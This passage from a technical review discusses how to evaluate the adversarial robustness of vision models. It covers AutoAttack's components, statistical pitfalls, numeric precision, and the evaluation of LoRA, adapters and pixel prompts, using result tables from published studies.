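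3. Project the current point and the original image onto that surface, and move to a weighted average of the two results.
4. If the model misclassifies the new point, save it if it is the closest error so far, then move part of the way back towards the original image.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The attack succeeds if the closest error lies within the budget. Under the $\ell_\infty$ rule, the distance to the flat surface is

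$$\frac{|z_y - z_t|}{\left\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_t)\right\|_1}$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the top and bottom equally, so FAB is also insensitive to scale. It still needs a gradient that points somewhere useful.

Square, introduced in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), is a random search that uses only the model's output scores and needs no gradient. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by the full budget in every colour channel. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and sets the change inside it to plus or minus the full budget, with one random sign for each channel. It keeps the new square only if this reduces the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival. The squares shrink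 on a fixed schedule, and the search stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares for Square Attack partly because convolutional networks are sensitive to them. That argument is weaker for vision transformers, which are the backbones in most prompt and adapter papers, so a failed Square Attack may be slightly less reassuring for those models.

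### What the standard version runs

| Order | Attack | Work per surviving image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD with cross-entropy (APGD-CE) | One run of 100 iterations |
| 2 | APGD with targeted DLR (APGD-T) | 100 iterations for each of nine target classes |
| 3 | Targeted FAB (FAB-T) | 100 iterations for each of nine target classes |
| 4 | Square | One run of up to 5,000 queries |

The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Each attack runs only on images that survived the earlier ones, which saves time but makes the figures in the log cumulative. For example, "robust accuracy after FAB-T" is the share of images that survived all of the first three attacks.

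Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on the full test set. The table gives their results for five CIFAR-10 models at a budget of about 8/255. One model uses Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and the other four use later defences by Atzmon et al., Pang et al., Xiao et al., and Wang and Zhang.

| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
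| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

For plain adversarial training, the results of the three gradient attacks differed by at most half a point. On Pang and colleagues' model, APGD-CE broke only about 4% of the images, whereas the same algorithm with the DLR loss broke all of them. On Xiao and colleagues' model, FAB broke no images, and Square broke more than any gradient attack. APGD-T was the most dependable of the four across all the models, since it was never more than 12 points behind the best attack.

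### Counting survivors and sampling error

Only images that survive every attack count as robust. Suppose that 420 of 1,000 images survive attack A, 400 survive attack B and 310 survive both. Robust accuracy is 31.0%. Using only the better attack would give 40.0%, and averaging the two would give 41.0%. Both figures are too high because a real attacker would use whichever attack works on a given image. Here, attack A broke 90 images that attack B missed, and attack B broke 110 that attack A missed.

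The same rule applies to attacks outside AutoAttack. If an evaluator has also run PGD or CW on the same images at the same budget, any image that either attack broke should count as broken. The combined robust accuracy then can't exceed the robust accuracy under any single attack.

With 1,000 images, chance also matters. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{1000}} \approx 0.0146$$

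and 1.96 times this gives a 95% interval of about ±2.9 points, or 28.1% to 33.9%. With 10,000 images it would be ±0.9 points. The interval covers only the choice of test images. It does not allow for attacks that a better search would have won, which can only lower the true figure.

A model can appear more accurate under attack than without one if the two accuracies are measured on different samples. *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense* reports that an undefended CLIP model gets 50.02% accuracy without an attack and 52.30% under attack on PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. The clean accuracy comes from the whole test set and the robust accuracy from only 1,000 random images, so chance can easily explain the difference.

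When two models are tested on separate samples of 1,000 images, the interval for the difference between them is around ±4 points. Testing both on the same images usually narrows it, because only the images where one model withstands the attack and the other fails affect the difference. If, out of 1,000 images, there are 60 where only the defended model withstands the attack and 30 where only the baseline does, the gain is 3.0 points, with an interval of about ±1.9.

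### What AutoAttack assumes about the model

AutoAttack treats the model as a fixed function from pixels to class scores. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) uses it to rank defences on a public leaderboard, and admits only models that return the same output each time for the same input, have gradients that are generally not zero, and contain no optimisation loop at inference. The paper argues that most defences that break these rules make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

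Random outputs can make a model look more or less robust than it is. They hide weaknesses because APGD compares losses between iterations, and noise can make a bad step look good. FAB is affected most, since it returns images so close to the decision boundary that a slight change in the model can make it classify them correctly again. Random outputs can also make a model fail by chance. If a model classifies an image correctly 90% of the time and is checked once after each of the four attacks, it has a 34% chance of failing at least one check, even if the attacks have no effect. AutoAttack has a separate version for random models, which averages gradients over 20 draws. Running a batch twice and comparing the scores is enough to show whether a model needs this version.

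If the defence includes a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values, gradients can no longer guide the first three attacks, and only Square still works properly. The robust accuracy is then effectively the result of one random search with 5,000 queries.

Square needs scores that change with the image, so a wrapper that returns only the predicted label gives it almost nothing to compare. Returning probabilities instead of logits is a subtler mistake. Once the softmax rounds the correct class to 1 and the rest to 0, the margin that Square tries to reduce is constant. The DLR loss is constant too, even though it was designed to avoid problems with the scale of the logits.

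The function that AutoAttack receives must also contain the whole defended model. If it contains only the backbone, the result is a base-model attack, even for Square, because its queries go to a model without the defence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* that unmodified CLIP kept an average of 2.29% accuracy on ten datasets under PGD-10 at only 1/255. On such a backbone, APGD-CE would break nearly every image and leave few for the other three attacks. Running AutoAttack on the backbone is therefore little more than running APGD-CE once and then testing the resulting images on the defended model, and a high score on that test is not evidence of robustness.

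### The shortened version in CLIP papers

Many CLIP papers report results under "AutoAttack" after running only APGD-CE and APGD-DLR. The two papers just mentioned both do this and cite earlier CLIP work as precedent. On the two-class PCAM dataset, the energy-guided defence paper runs APGD-CE alone, because DLR does not apply.

Liu and colleagues keep CLIP's encoders frozen and train small networks that adjust the image and text prompts in response to each other. Their defended model also combines predictions from 32 randomly altered copies of each image. They say they chose the two APGD attacks to keep computation manageable while guarding against gradient masking, but both attacks rely on gradients, so they are poorly suited to detecting masking.

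Their results on DTD, a texture dataset, suggest that the shortened version missed many adversarial examples. All four rows below use a budget of 1/255. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 38.95% |
| APGD-CE and APGD-DLR | 38.95% |
| PGD-100, one draw per step | 34.28% |
| PGD-100 with EOT, four draws per step | 28.72% |

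On Liu and colleagues' model, the supposedly stronger APGD pair left exactly the same accuracy as ten steps of PGD. On four other prompt-based defences in the same comparison, the pair reduced accuracy by 2 to 7 points more than PGD did. Averaging over four draws then lowered the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' model by another 10 points. At 1/255, the averaged attack left accuracy below the 31.86% that the APGD pair left at 4/255.

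The four rows may not all describe the same trained model. Liu and colleagues state that the model attacked with the APGD pair was trained on 16 examples per class, but its clean accuracy of 44.86% matches that of the model trained on ImageNet, which the other rows use. If it was the 16-example model, the discrepancy is larger, because EOT reduced that model's accuracy to 19.28%.

The shortened version is also weaker if "APGD-DLR" means the untargeted loss. Croce and Hein compared the untargeted and targeted losses on 36 combinations of threat model and network from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the targeted loss gave lower accuracy on 35. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model at 4/255, accuracy was 32.0% with the untargeted loss and 27.7% with the targeted one. On one CIFAR-10 defence the difference was 12.5 points. Papers should therefore report the loss and the number of targets.

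### Which components matter

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, measured what each stage contributes. They attacked four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Three were adversarially trained (two convolutional networks and the vision transformer XCiT-L12), and the fourth was a sparse ResNet-18 that relies on obfuscated gradients. The table gives the share of images broken after each stage, without random starts or EOT.

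| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| Plus APGD-T | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
| Plus FAB-T | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| Plus Square | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% |

On the three adversarially trained models, FAB and Square together broke at most one more image in a thousand but took most of the running time. For the WideResNet, the first two attacks finished in 556 seconds, and the full sequence took 2,449 seconds. Adding random starts or EOT changed the final figures for these models by at most 0.2 points.

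The sparse network is different. Without Square, its robust accuracy would have been 24.4%, and with Square it was 13.5%.

Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks are mostly overhead for models that do not obfuscate gradients. The energy-guided defence paper offers some support, since APGD-T alone came within 0.6 points of the full AutoAttack result on five adversarially trained ImageNet models. But an evaluator testing a new prompt or adapter does not know in advance whether the model obfuscates gradients, and leaving out Square removes the attack most likely to reveal it.

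FAB is easier to leave out, since it added nothing on the sparse network. It did help against some older defences, such as Wang and Zhang's, where it succeeded on more images than APGD-T.

If the full sequence takes too much compute, a reasonable compromise is to run both APGD attacks on every image and Square on a random sample of the images that neither breaks. On the sparse network, Square broke 109 of the 244 remaining images, so even a sample of 50 would have exposed the weakness. If Square breaks none of 100 sampled images, it would probably break fewer than 3% of all the remaining images.

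### Loss scale and 16-bit arithmetic

CLIP divides cosine similarities by a temperature of about 0.01, which makes the scale problem more likely. A similarity gap of 0.17 between the correct class and the runner-up becomes a logit gap of 17, and the runner-up's probability is then about $e^{-17}$, or $4.1 \times 10^{-8}$. The smallest positive number in float16, a common 16-bit format, is about $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$, and anything below half of that rounds to zero.

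The other part of the cross-entropy gradient vanishes sooner because it contains the factor $p_y - 1$, which is exactly zero once $p_y$ rounds to 1. The table gives the cosine gap at which each part vanishes, assuming a temperature of 0.01 and only one serious competing class. bfloat16 also has 16 bits but covers a wider range of numbers with less precision.

| Number format | $p_y$ rounds to 1 | Runner-up's probability rounds to 0 |
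|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.173 | About 1 |
| float16 | 0.083 | 0.173 |
| bfloat16 | 0.062 | About 0.9 |

In float16, a gap above 0.173 therefore leaves the attack with no gradient. At smaller gaps, a tiny gradient works as well as a large one until it rounds to zero, because PGD and APGD use only the gradient's sign under the $\ell_\infty$ rule. But backpropagation multiplies these probabilities by other small numbers on the way to the pixels, so some gradient entries may round to zero at smaller gaps than the table suggests.

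It is unclear whether real CLIP models often have gaps this large, or how much 16-bit arithmetic inflates their robust accuracy. A gap of 0.17 corresponds to 99.999996% confidence, while 99% confidence requires a gap of only 0.046. Models that misclassify half of a difficult dataset should rarely be that confident. Croce and colleagues also found that most adversarially trained models in RobustBench were underconfident, which makes vanishing gradients less likely. However, training a text prompt can move the class vectors apart and widen the gaps.

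Rounding also affects the image. For bright pixels, with values between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring float16 values are about 0.0005 apart and neighbouring bfloat16 values about 0.004 apart. A budget of 1/255 is also about 0.004, so a bright pixel stored in bfloat16 can move only to the next value up or down. In float16 with the same budget, once APGD's step has been halved six times, it is too small to change a bright pixel.

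These problems are cheap to check for:

- Compute the gradients with a 32-bit copy of the model, and keep the image and the change in 32-bit form. If the deployed model runs in 16 bits, test the finished images on that version.
- Record the cosine gaps on clean images and the share of pixel gradients that are exactly zero.
- Repeat APGD-CE with the final logits divided by 10 and by 100. This leaves the predictions alone, so if robust accuracy falls, the original attack was too weak.

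Removing the temperature altogether is not a safe fix. With raw cosines as logits, the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability, so a cross-entropy attack pushes the correct class's logit below the average of the others instead of below that of the highest-scoring wrong class.

### When to go beyond AutoAttack

A fixed set of prompt tokens, a learned text prompt, an adapter or a LoRA module normally meets all of AutoAttack's assumptions, provided the wrapper includes it. A small network that generates prompts from the image does too, if it is deterministic and differentiable. The standard version is a fair first test for these designs. Defences that draw random views or tune something for each image need an attack designed for them from the start.

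AutoAttack warns the user if Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, because a search without gradients should not beat attacks that use them. Croce and colleagues added this warning after examining Xiao and colleagues' defence. AutoAttack had cut that model's accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, and running Square from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.4%. An evaluator who sees the warning should therefore treat the result as a loose upper bound on robust accuracy and first try more restarts.

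The bound may be loose even when there is no warning. The automated search for adaptive attacks beat AutoAttack on many defences, and stronger general attacks also exist. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes one that lets the image exceed the budget during the search, then brings it back within the budget. On 105 robust models, it had a higher success rate than AutoAttack and needed far less computation.

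The software can fail too. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and that some have bugs or are weaker than the original without any warning. A simple safeguard is to run the installed version of AutoAttack on a model with a known result before testing a new defence. For instance, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model should have about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, within 3 points on a sample of 1,000 images.

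## Evaluating adapters and LoRA

Adapters and LoRA are easier to attack correctly than prompt tokens, because they sit inside the layers and software that loads the tuned model normally loads them too. Once a developer merges LoRA's matrices into the frozen weights, an attack cannot leave them out, but the merge has to use the right scale. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, include a constant $\alpha$ that sets the size of the change:

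$$W = W_0 + \alpha AB$$

Some versions of LoRA divide $\alpha$ by the rank $r$, the number of columns in $A$, and merging with the wrong constant produces a different model. Comparing the class scores on a few images before and after merging will reveal this error.

An adapter has a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between its two matrices, so a developer cannot merge it, but the signal from the pixels to the answer still passes through it. Given a layer's output $h$, the adapter returns $h + W_{up}\,\sigma(W_{down}h)$. Its derivative is

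$$I + W_{up}\,\mathrm{diag}\left(\sigma'(W_{down}h)\right)W_{down}$$

Standard software computes this without any special handling. With the adapter switched off, only the identity matrix $I$ remains.

### Wrong modes and wrong checkpoints

Many software libraries let the user switch a module off, and an attack run with the module off is a base-model attack. The model should also be in evaluation mode. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), for example, describes LoRA modules trained with dropout, which randomly sets 10% of values to zero. If dropout stays on during the attack, the model's outputs become random and the standard version of AutoAttack is no longer suitable.

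*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) uses LoRA only during training. The LoRA branch learns from clean images and supplies target probabilities for the backbone, which trains on adversarial images. AutoLoRa discards the branch after training, so an evaluation should attack the backbone alone, with the branch removed. Despite its name, AutoLoRa retrains every backbone weight, so it is not a frozen-backbone defence.

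The choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the mode. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer in seven ways without adversarial training and attacked it repeatedly during training with 15-step PGD at 1/255. On Caltech256, a set of everyday photographs, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning all reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Clean and robust accuracy should therefore be measured at the same checkpoint.

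Xu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the test set. This favours whichever checkpoint happened to do well on those images against that attack. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set avoids the problem.

### Attacks computed on a different module

Ruan and colleagues found the 21-point gap between base-model and direct attacks on LoRA in a larger comparison. They computed adversarial images with PGD on each of five models, all tuned without adversarial training, and tested every model on each set of images. The table gives mean accuracy over the 19 datasets. The serial adapter processes a layer's output, while the parallel adapter runs beside part of the layer.

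| Model used to compute the attack | Linear head | Prompt tokens | Serial adapter | Parallel adapter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.3% | 59.5% | 67.4% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| Linear head | **23.0%** | 37.1% | 52.8% | 49.8% | 53.1% |
| Prompt tokens | 29.9% | **25.3%** | 52.4% | 49.9% | 53.0% |
| Serial adapter | 36.7% | 43.3% | **31.3%** | 40.7% | 49.1% |
| Parallel adapter | 32.3% | 39.9% | 40.1% | **31.0%** | 47.8% |
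| LoRA | 37.3% | 44.3% | 50.0% | 49.4% | **32.0%** |

The bold figures come from attacking each model directly. The linear-head model has an unchanged backbone, so its row is the closest to a base-model attack. Such an attack overstates accuracy by 12 points for prompt tokens, 19 for the parallel adapter and 22 for the serial adapter. It lowers LoRA's accuracy by less than 15 points, while the direct attack lowers it by almost 36.

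Even when the adversarial images are computed on the other type of adapter, measured accuracy is about 9 points higher than under direct attack. Ruan and colleagues correctly conclude that LoRA best withstands images computed on other models, but under direct attack LoRA and the two adapters are within about a point of each other.

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, adversarial images computed on the original backbone remained effective after LoRA tuning but much less so after full fine-tuning. A public backbone is therefore a useful starting point for transfer attacks. However, these attacks are unsuitable for comparing tuning methods, because they favour whichever method changes the backbone most.

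### FullLoRA under four attacks

The most thorough evaluation of LoRA as a defence comes from Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*. They started with transformers that had ordinary ImageNet pretraining, kept the weights frozen and trained only small modules on PGD-10 images. Their LNLoRA module normalises its input before applying the two thin matrices:

$$h = Wx + BA \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x)$$

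The normalisation LN depends on the mean and spread of each input, so LNLoRA cannot be merged into $W$. It is still differentiable, so PGD can compute gradients through it normally.

FullLoRA puts these modules in the patch embedding, the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer, and the classification head. The ordinary LoRA baseline covers only the attention and feed-forward parts. On ViT-B, FullLoRA trains 4.85 million parameters, compared with 4.72 million for LoRA and 85 million for full adversarial fine-tuning.

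All the attacks below use a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the drop from PGD-20 to AutoAttack in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Method | Clean | CW-20 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Full | 82.83% | 50.26% | 52.85% | 52.56% | 48.26% | 4.6 |
| | LoRA | 84.11% | 47.14% | 49.96% | 49.74% | 45.13% | 4.8 |
| | FullLoRA | 87.16% | 50.36% | 51.50% | 51.04% | 46.97% | 4.5 |
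| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | Full | 79.94% | 48.02% | 50.84% | 50.62% | 46.22% | 4.6 |
| | LoRA | 78.31% | 44.87% | 46.10% | 45.98% | 41.37% | 4.7 |
| | FullLoRA | 78.97% | 45.69% | 48.57% | 48.41% | 44.95% | 3.6 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | Full | 81.29% | 48.36% | 50.99% | 50.88% | 46.57% | 4.4 |
| | LoRA | 80.94% | 45.32% | 46.50% | 46.37% | 43.08% | 3.4 |
| | FullLoRA | 83.66% | 46.78% | 48.23% | 48.13% | 44.21% | 4.0 |
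| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | Full | 61.02% | 28.61% | 30.58% | 30.43% | 27.49% | 3.1 |
| | LoRA | 63.91% | 24.58% | 25.83% | 25.71% | 22.53% | 3.3 |
| | FullLoRA | 61.23% | 25.86% | 28.40% | 28.21% | 25.80% | 2.6 |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | Full | 44.79% | 24.47% | 23.46% | 22.29% | 22.07% | 1.4 |
| | LoRA | 45.12% | 21.37% | 19.79% | 19.01% | 18.42% | 1.4 |
| | FullLoRA | 45.25% | 23.73% | 22.22% | 21.09% | 20.80% | 1.4 |
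| ViT-B, Imagenette | Full | 93.40% | 69.00% | 68.80% | 68.60% | 67.60% | 1.2 |
| | LoRA | 94.00% | 63.80% | 62.00% | 61.20% | 60.00% | 2.0 |
| | FullLoRA | 93.48% | 66.26% | 66.28% | 65.64% | 64.02% | 2.3 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | Full | 73.82% | 52.96% | 51.73% | 48.29% | 47.39% | 4.3 |
| | LoRA | 73.84% | 47.12% | 45.61% | 44.85% | 42.32% | 3.3 |
| | FullLoRA | 73.98% | 49.37% | 48.04% | 46.78% | 45.17% | 2.9 |

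These results do not look like gradient masking. The drops are small, and models with a module lose about as much as fully trained models, which have no module. On the three CIFAR-10 models, FullLoRA was also 7 to 9 points more accurate under ZOO, an attack that uses no gradients, than under PGD-20.

AutoAttack may still have missed some adversarial images. Yuan and colleagues also tested a model in which they trained only the backbone's normalisation layers. On Imagenette, its accuracy was 23.6% under CW-20 but 27.6% under AutoAttack. If both attacks used the same 500 test images, CW-20 fooled the model on at least 20 that AutoAttack missed. However, AutoAttack gives the lowest accuracy in every row of the table above.

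Under AutoAttack, FullLoRA beats LoRA by 1.1 to 4.0 points and trails full fine-tuning by 1.3 to 3.6. Calling it "comparable" to full fine-tuning is fair on CIFAR-10 with a ViT, but somewhat generous on Imagenette.

About 60% of the new module's improvement over LoRA on CIFAR-10 disappears when LoRA is applied to the same parts of the network. When Yuan and colleagues put ordinary LoRA in all four places, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 45.13% to 46.26%. Adding the normalisation raised it to 46.94%.

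### AutoAttack results from 2025 and 2026

A later study, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), found an even smaller benefit. It trained LoRA and LNLoRA on the same three architectures, also with rank 32 and a budget of 8/255. The table shows LNLoRA's advantage over LoRA under AutoAttack in both studies, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Original study | 2026 study |
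|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 1.84 | 0.44 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 3.58 | 0.39 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 1.13 | −0.01 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 3.27 | 0.04 |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 2.38 | 0.84 |

With two other adversarial training losses, TRADES and MART, LNLoRA did slightly worse than LoRA in the 2026 study.

LoRA also did worse than in the original study. Its accuracy on TinyImageNet under AutoAttack was 4.89%, compared with 14.92% for full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues attribute this low accuracy to the limits of low-rank updates. But Yuan and colleagues had obtained 18.42% with LoRA at the same rank, so rank alone cannot explain the result.

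The learning rate is a plausible reason. Yuan and colleagues used 5 for LoRA and FullLoRA and 0.1 for full fine-tuning, whereas Wang and colleagues give a single initial rate of 0.04, so LoRA may have trained too slowly in the latter study to be a fair baseline. The studies also used different image sizes for TinyImageNet, and Wang and colleagues may have put LNLoRA in fewer parts of the network. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method would help test this explanation.

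DoRA, a LoRA variant that applies the low-rank change only to the direction of each weight vector, reached 40.29% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 1.7 points above LoRA. Wang and colleagues' own method reached 41.61%, but it changes selected backbone weights instead of adding a module.

In both studies, adversarially trained LoRA made ViT-B substantially more robust on CIFAR-10. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from the original model's 0% to 45% in one study and 39% in the other. The additional benefit of LNLoRA is much less certain.

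Other recent results are labelled AutoAttack but do not establish robustness. Liao and colleagues put LoRA in a small network after a frozen encoder that handles images, sound and other inputs. On thermal images with two classes, their model's accuracy rose from 68.8% on clean images to 92.2% under attack at 2/255, 97.2% at 4/255 and 98.8% at 8/255.

If both figures use the same images, a working attack cannot raise accuracy like this, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged and every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255. A likely explanation is that the attacked images were generated using an earlier version of the model. Liao and colleagues generated their training images in advance, and the new network may have learned to recognise the attack's changes. With only two classes, an attack always pushes an image away from its true class and towards the other, so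 the direction of the change can reveal the true class. On ImageNet, where this shortcut is harder to use, the same training gave only 4.1% accuracy at 8/255.

*Elytra* (2025) reports about 98% to 99% accuracy under AutoAttack for a transformer with a LoRA patch, almost the same as its accuracy on clean images. A patch trained on a fixed set of attacked images could reach this accuracy on similar images without resisting new attacks. Running AutoAttack again on the patched model would show whether it resists them.

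### Robustness inherited from the backbone

A module can also seem to add robustness that the backbone already had. The control is to train the same module in the same way on a standard backbone and an adversarially pretrained one, and to train a linear classification head alone on each. The head-only results show how robust each backbone is without the module.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*. Both ViT-B backbones below were pretrained on ImageNet, one normally and the other on adversarial images at 4/255. Hua and colleagues trained each combination on PGD-7 images at 8/255 and tested it with PGD-10 at the same budget.

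| Trained parts | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech256, standard | Caltech256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 0.21% | 35.81% | 0.50% | 48.22% |
| Adapter and head | 29.13% | 52.63% | 10.94% | 46.51% |
| LoRA and head | 47.68% | 56.28% | 1.07% | 45.16% |
| Prompt tokens and head | 31.40% | 54.25% | 9.89% | 46.79% |
| Whole model | 50.45% | 51.62% | 25.91% | 36.68% |

On CIFAR-10, LoRA supplies most of the robustness itself, reaching 47.68% on a backbone that has almost none. An adapter on the same backbone reaches 29.13%, and switching to the robust backbone adds 23.5 points. On Caltech256, an adapter on the robust backbone reaches 46.51%, slightly less than the linear head alone. If a paper reported only the adapter's result, readers could easily think the adapter had produced that robustness.

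LoRA's clean accuracy on Caltech256 was only 1.01%, so the model had failed to learn the task, and the 1.07% result is not a fair measure of what LoRA can do. A larger standard backbone did not make up for the lack of robust pretraining. LoRA reached 41.01% on CIFAR-10 with CLIP's image encoder.

Hua and colleagues also tried to separate the robustness inherited from the backbone from what the adapter learned, by tuning on clean images only. On Caltech256, this left a robust accuracy of 9.65%. Adversarial tuning scored 36.86 points higher, and they credit the tuning with that difference. This probably overstates what the adapter learned, since adversarial tuning of the same adapter on a standard backbone gave only 10.94%. Clean tuning may destroy inherited robustness that adversarial tuning preserves.

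The comparison between backbones relies on PGD-10, but Hua and colleagues also ran the standard AutoAttack on robust Swin-B backbones. The results for Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds, show how much the budget and the attack affect the ranking:

| Trained parts | PGD-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 45.45% | 30.9% | 73.5% |
| Adapter and head | 42.24% | 36.3% | 68.5% |
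| LoRA and head | 39.24% | 32.4% | 63.3% |

At 4/255, the budget used in pretraining, neither module improves on the linear head. At 8/255 both do, but PGD-10 gives the opposite ranking. The head's starting weights also affect accuracy. When Hua and colleagues first trained the head alone on adversarial images and then added LoRA, accuracy at 4/255 rose from 63.3% to 74.3%. This gain is larger than the difference between the adapter and LoRA, so a fair comparison needs the same starting head.

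A comparison of tuning methods also needs to use the same architecture. Hua and colleagues compare their Swin-B models with published AutoLoRa results for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, so that comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tuning method.

The backbone also appears to matter in AutoLoRa's own tests. On DTD, the texture dataset, a ResNet-18 tuned with AutoLoRa kept 9.63% accuracy under PGD-10 after standard pretraining and 27.34% after adversarial pretraining at 4/255. On the robust backbone, AutoLoRa beat TWINS, the best earlier method that Xu and colleagues tested, by only 2.47 points under PGD-10 and 1.04 points under AutoAttack.

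*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares full fine-tuning with training a linear head across 40 backbones, five of them adversarially pretrained, but it does not test LoRA or adapters. Adding LoRA and an adapter to that comparison, with AutoAttack at both the pretraining budget and the target budget, would show whether the CIFAR-10 results extend to other tasks.

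## Evaluating pixel prompts, including prompts chosen per class

A pixel prompt changes only the input image, so the defended model is $f(x+v)$, where $v$ is the trained pattern. An end-to-end attack is ordinary PGD, except that it must add $v$ before computing the gradient. The budget limits the attacker's change to the original image, so the projection keeps the attacked image within budget of $x$, not $x+v$. If the attacker leaves out $v$, the gradient comes from the same network at a different point, which can be far away because a prompt may change a pixel by much more than 8/255.

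No fixed pattern can keep $x+v$ between 0 and 1 for every image, so the software has to clip the sum or overwrite the pixels under the prompt. Where clipping takes effect, the gradient is zero and the attacker may be unable to change the pixel's value. The function under attack should include the clipping or overwriting because it is part of the defence, but the zero gradients are a good reason to run Square as well.

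### One prompt for every image

Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, tested prompts on a ResNet-18 with 94.92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each prompt was a frame eight pixels wide, covering three quarters of the 32-by-32 image. With an ordinary prompt, trained on clean images, the model had 94.48% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255.

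Chen and colleagues then trained a universal prompt adversarially, generating the training attacks against the model with the prompt applied. Robust accuracy rose to 16.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 27.75%. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label scores 10% under any attack, so the prompted model was only 6.9 points more robust than that. They conclude that a single pattern has too little capacity to counter changes that differ from image to image.

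*Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) describes a version of this training for CLIP that generates the adversarial change independently of the prompt. Leaving the prompt out of the attack in this way left Eskandar and colleagues' baseline prompt tokens with almost no robustness.

In *TARP-VP*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested universal prompts on larger backbones pretrained on ImageNet. They also trained a layer that maps the backbone's ImageNet labels to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. The transfer attack uses adversarial images computed on a separate ResNet-18.

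| Backbone | Ordinary prompt, white-box | Ordinary prompt, transfer | Adversarially trained prompt, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.33% | 35.61% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 57.09% | 35.99% | 0% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 40.29% | 39.76% | 0% |
| ViT | 19.28% | 51.95% | 0% |
| Swin | 0% | 57.80% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | 43.22% | 89.11% | 0% |

The 57.09% for ResNet-152 is almost certainly too high. Neither the backbone nor the prompt had any adversarial training, and adversarial images made with a much smaller network lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did. The two accuracies may come from different training epochs, since each is the best from any epoch, but that is unlikely to explain why accuracy was 21 points higher under the white-box attack.

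The 0% in the last column is also odd, because the trainable mapping layer could have kept 10% by learning to give the same answer every time. The result suggests that the training failed or used a different attack from the test, so it is weak evidence that adversarial training cannot work for these prompts.

The paper recommends judging such models by transfer attacks because white-box results vary so much between backbones. Prompts trained on adversarial images generated with a separate ResNet-18 kept 79.14% accuracy on Swin and 91.63% on ConvNeXt when attacked with images from the same ResNet-18. The paper calls this "transferred" robustness and reports no white-box attack on these prompts. With an ordinary prompt, Swin kept 57.80% accuracy under transfer attack but 0% under white-box attack, so the high figures may be weak evidence of robustness.

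### One prompt per class

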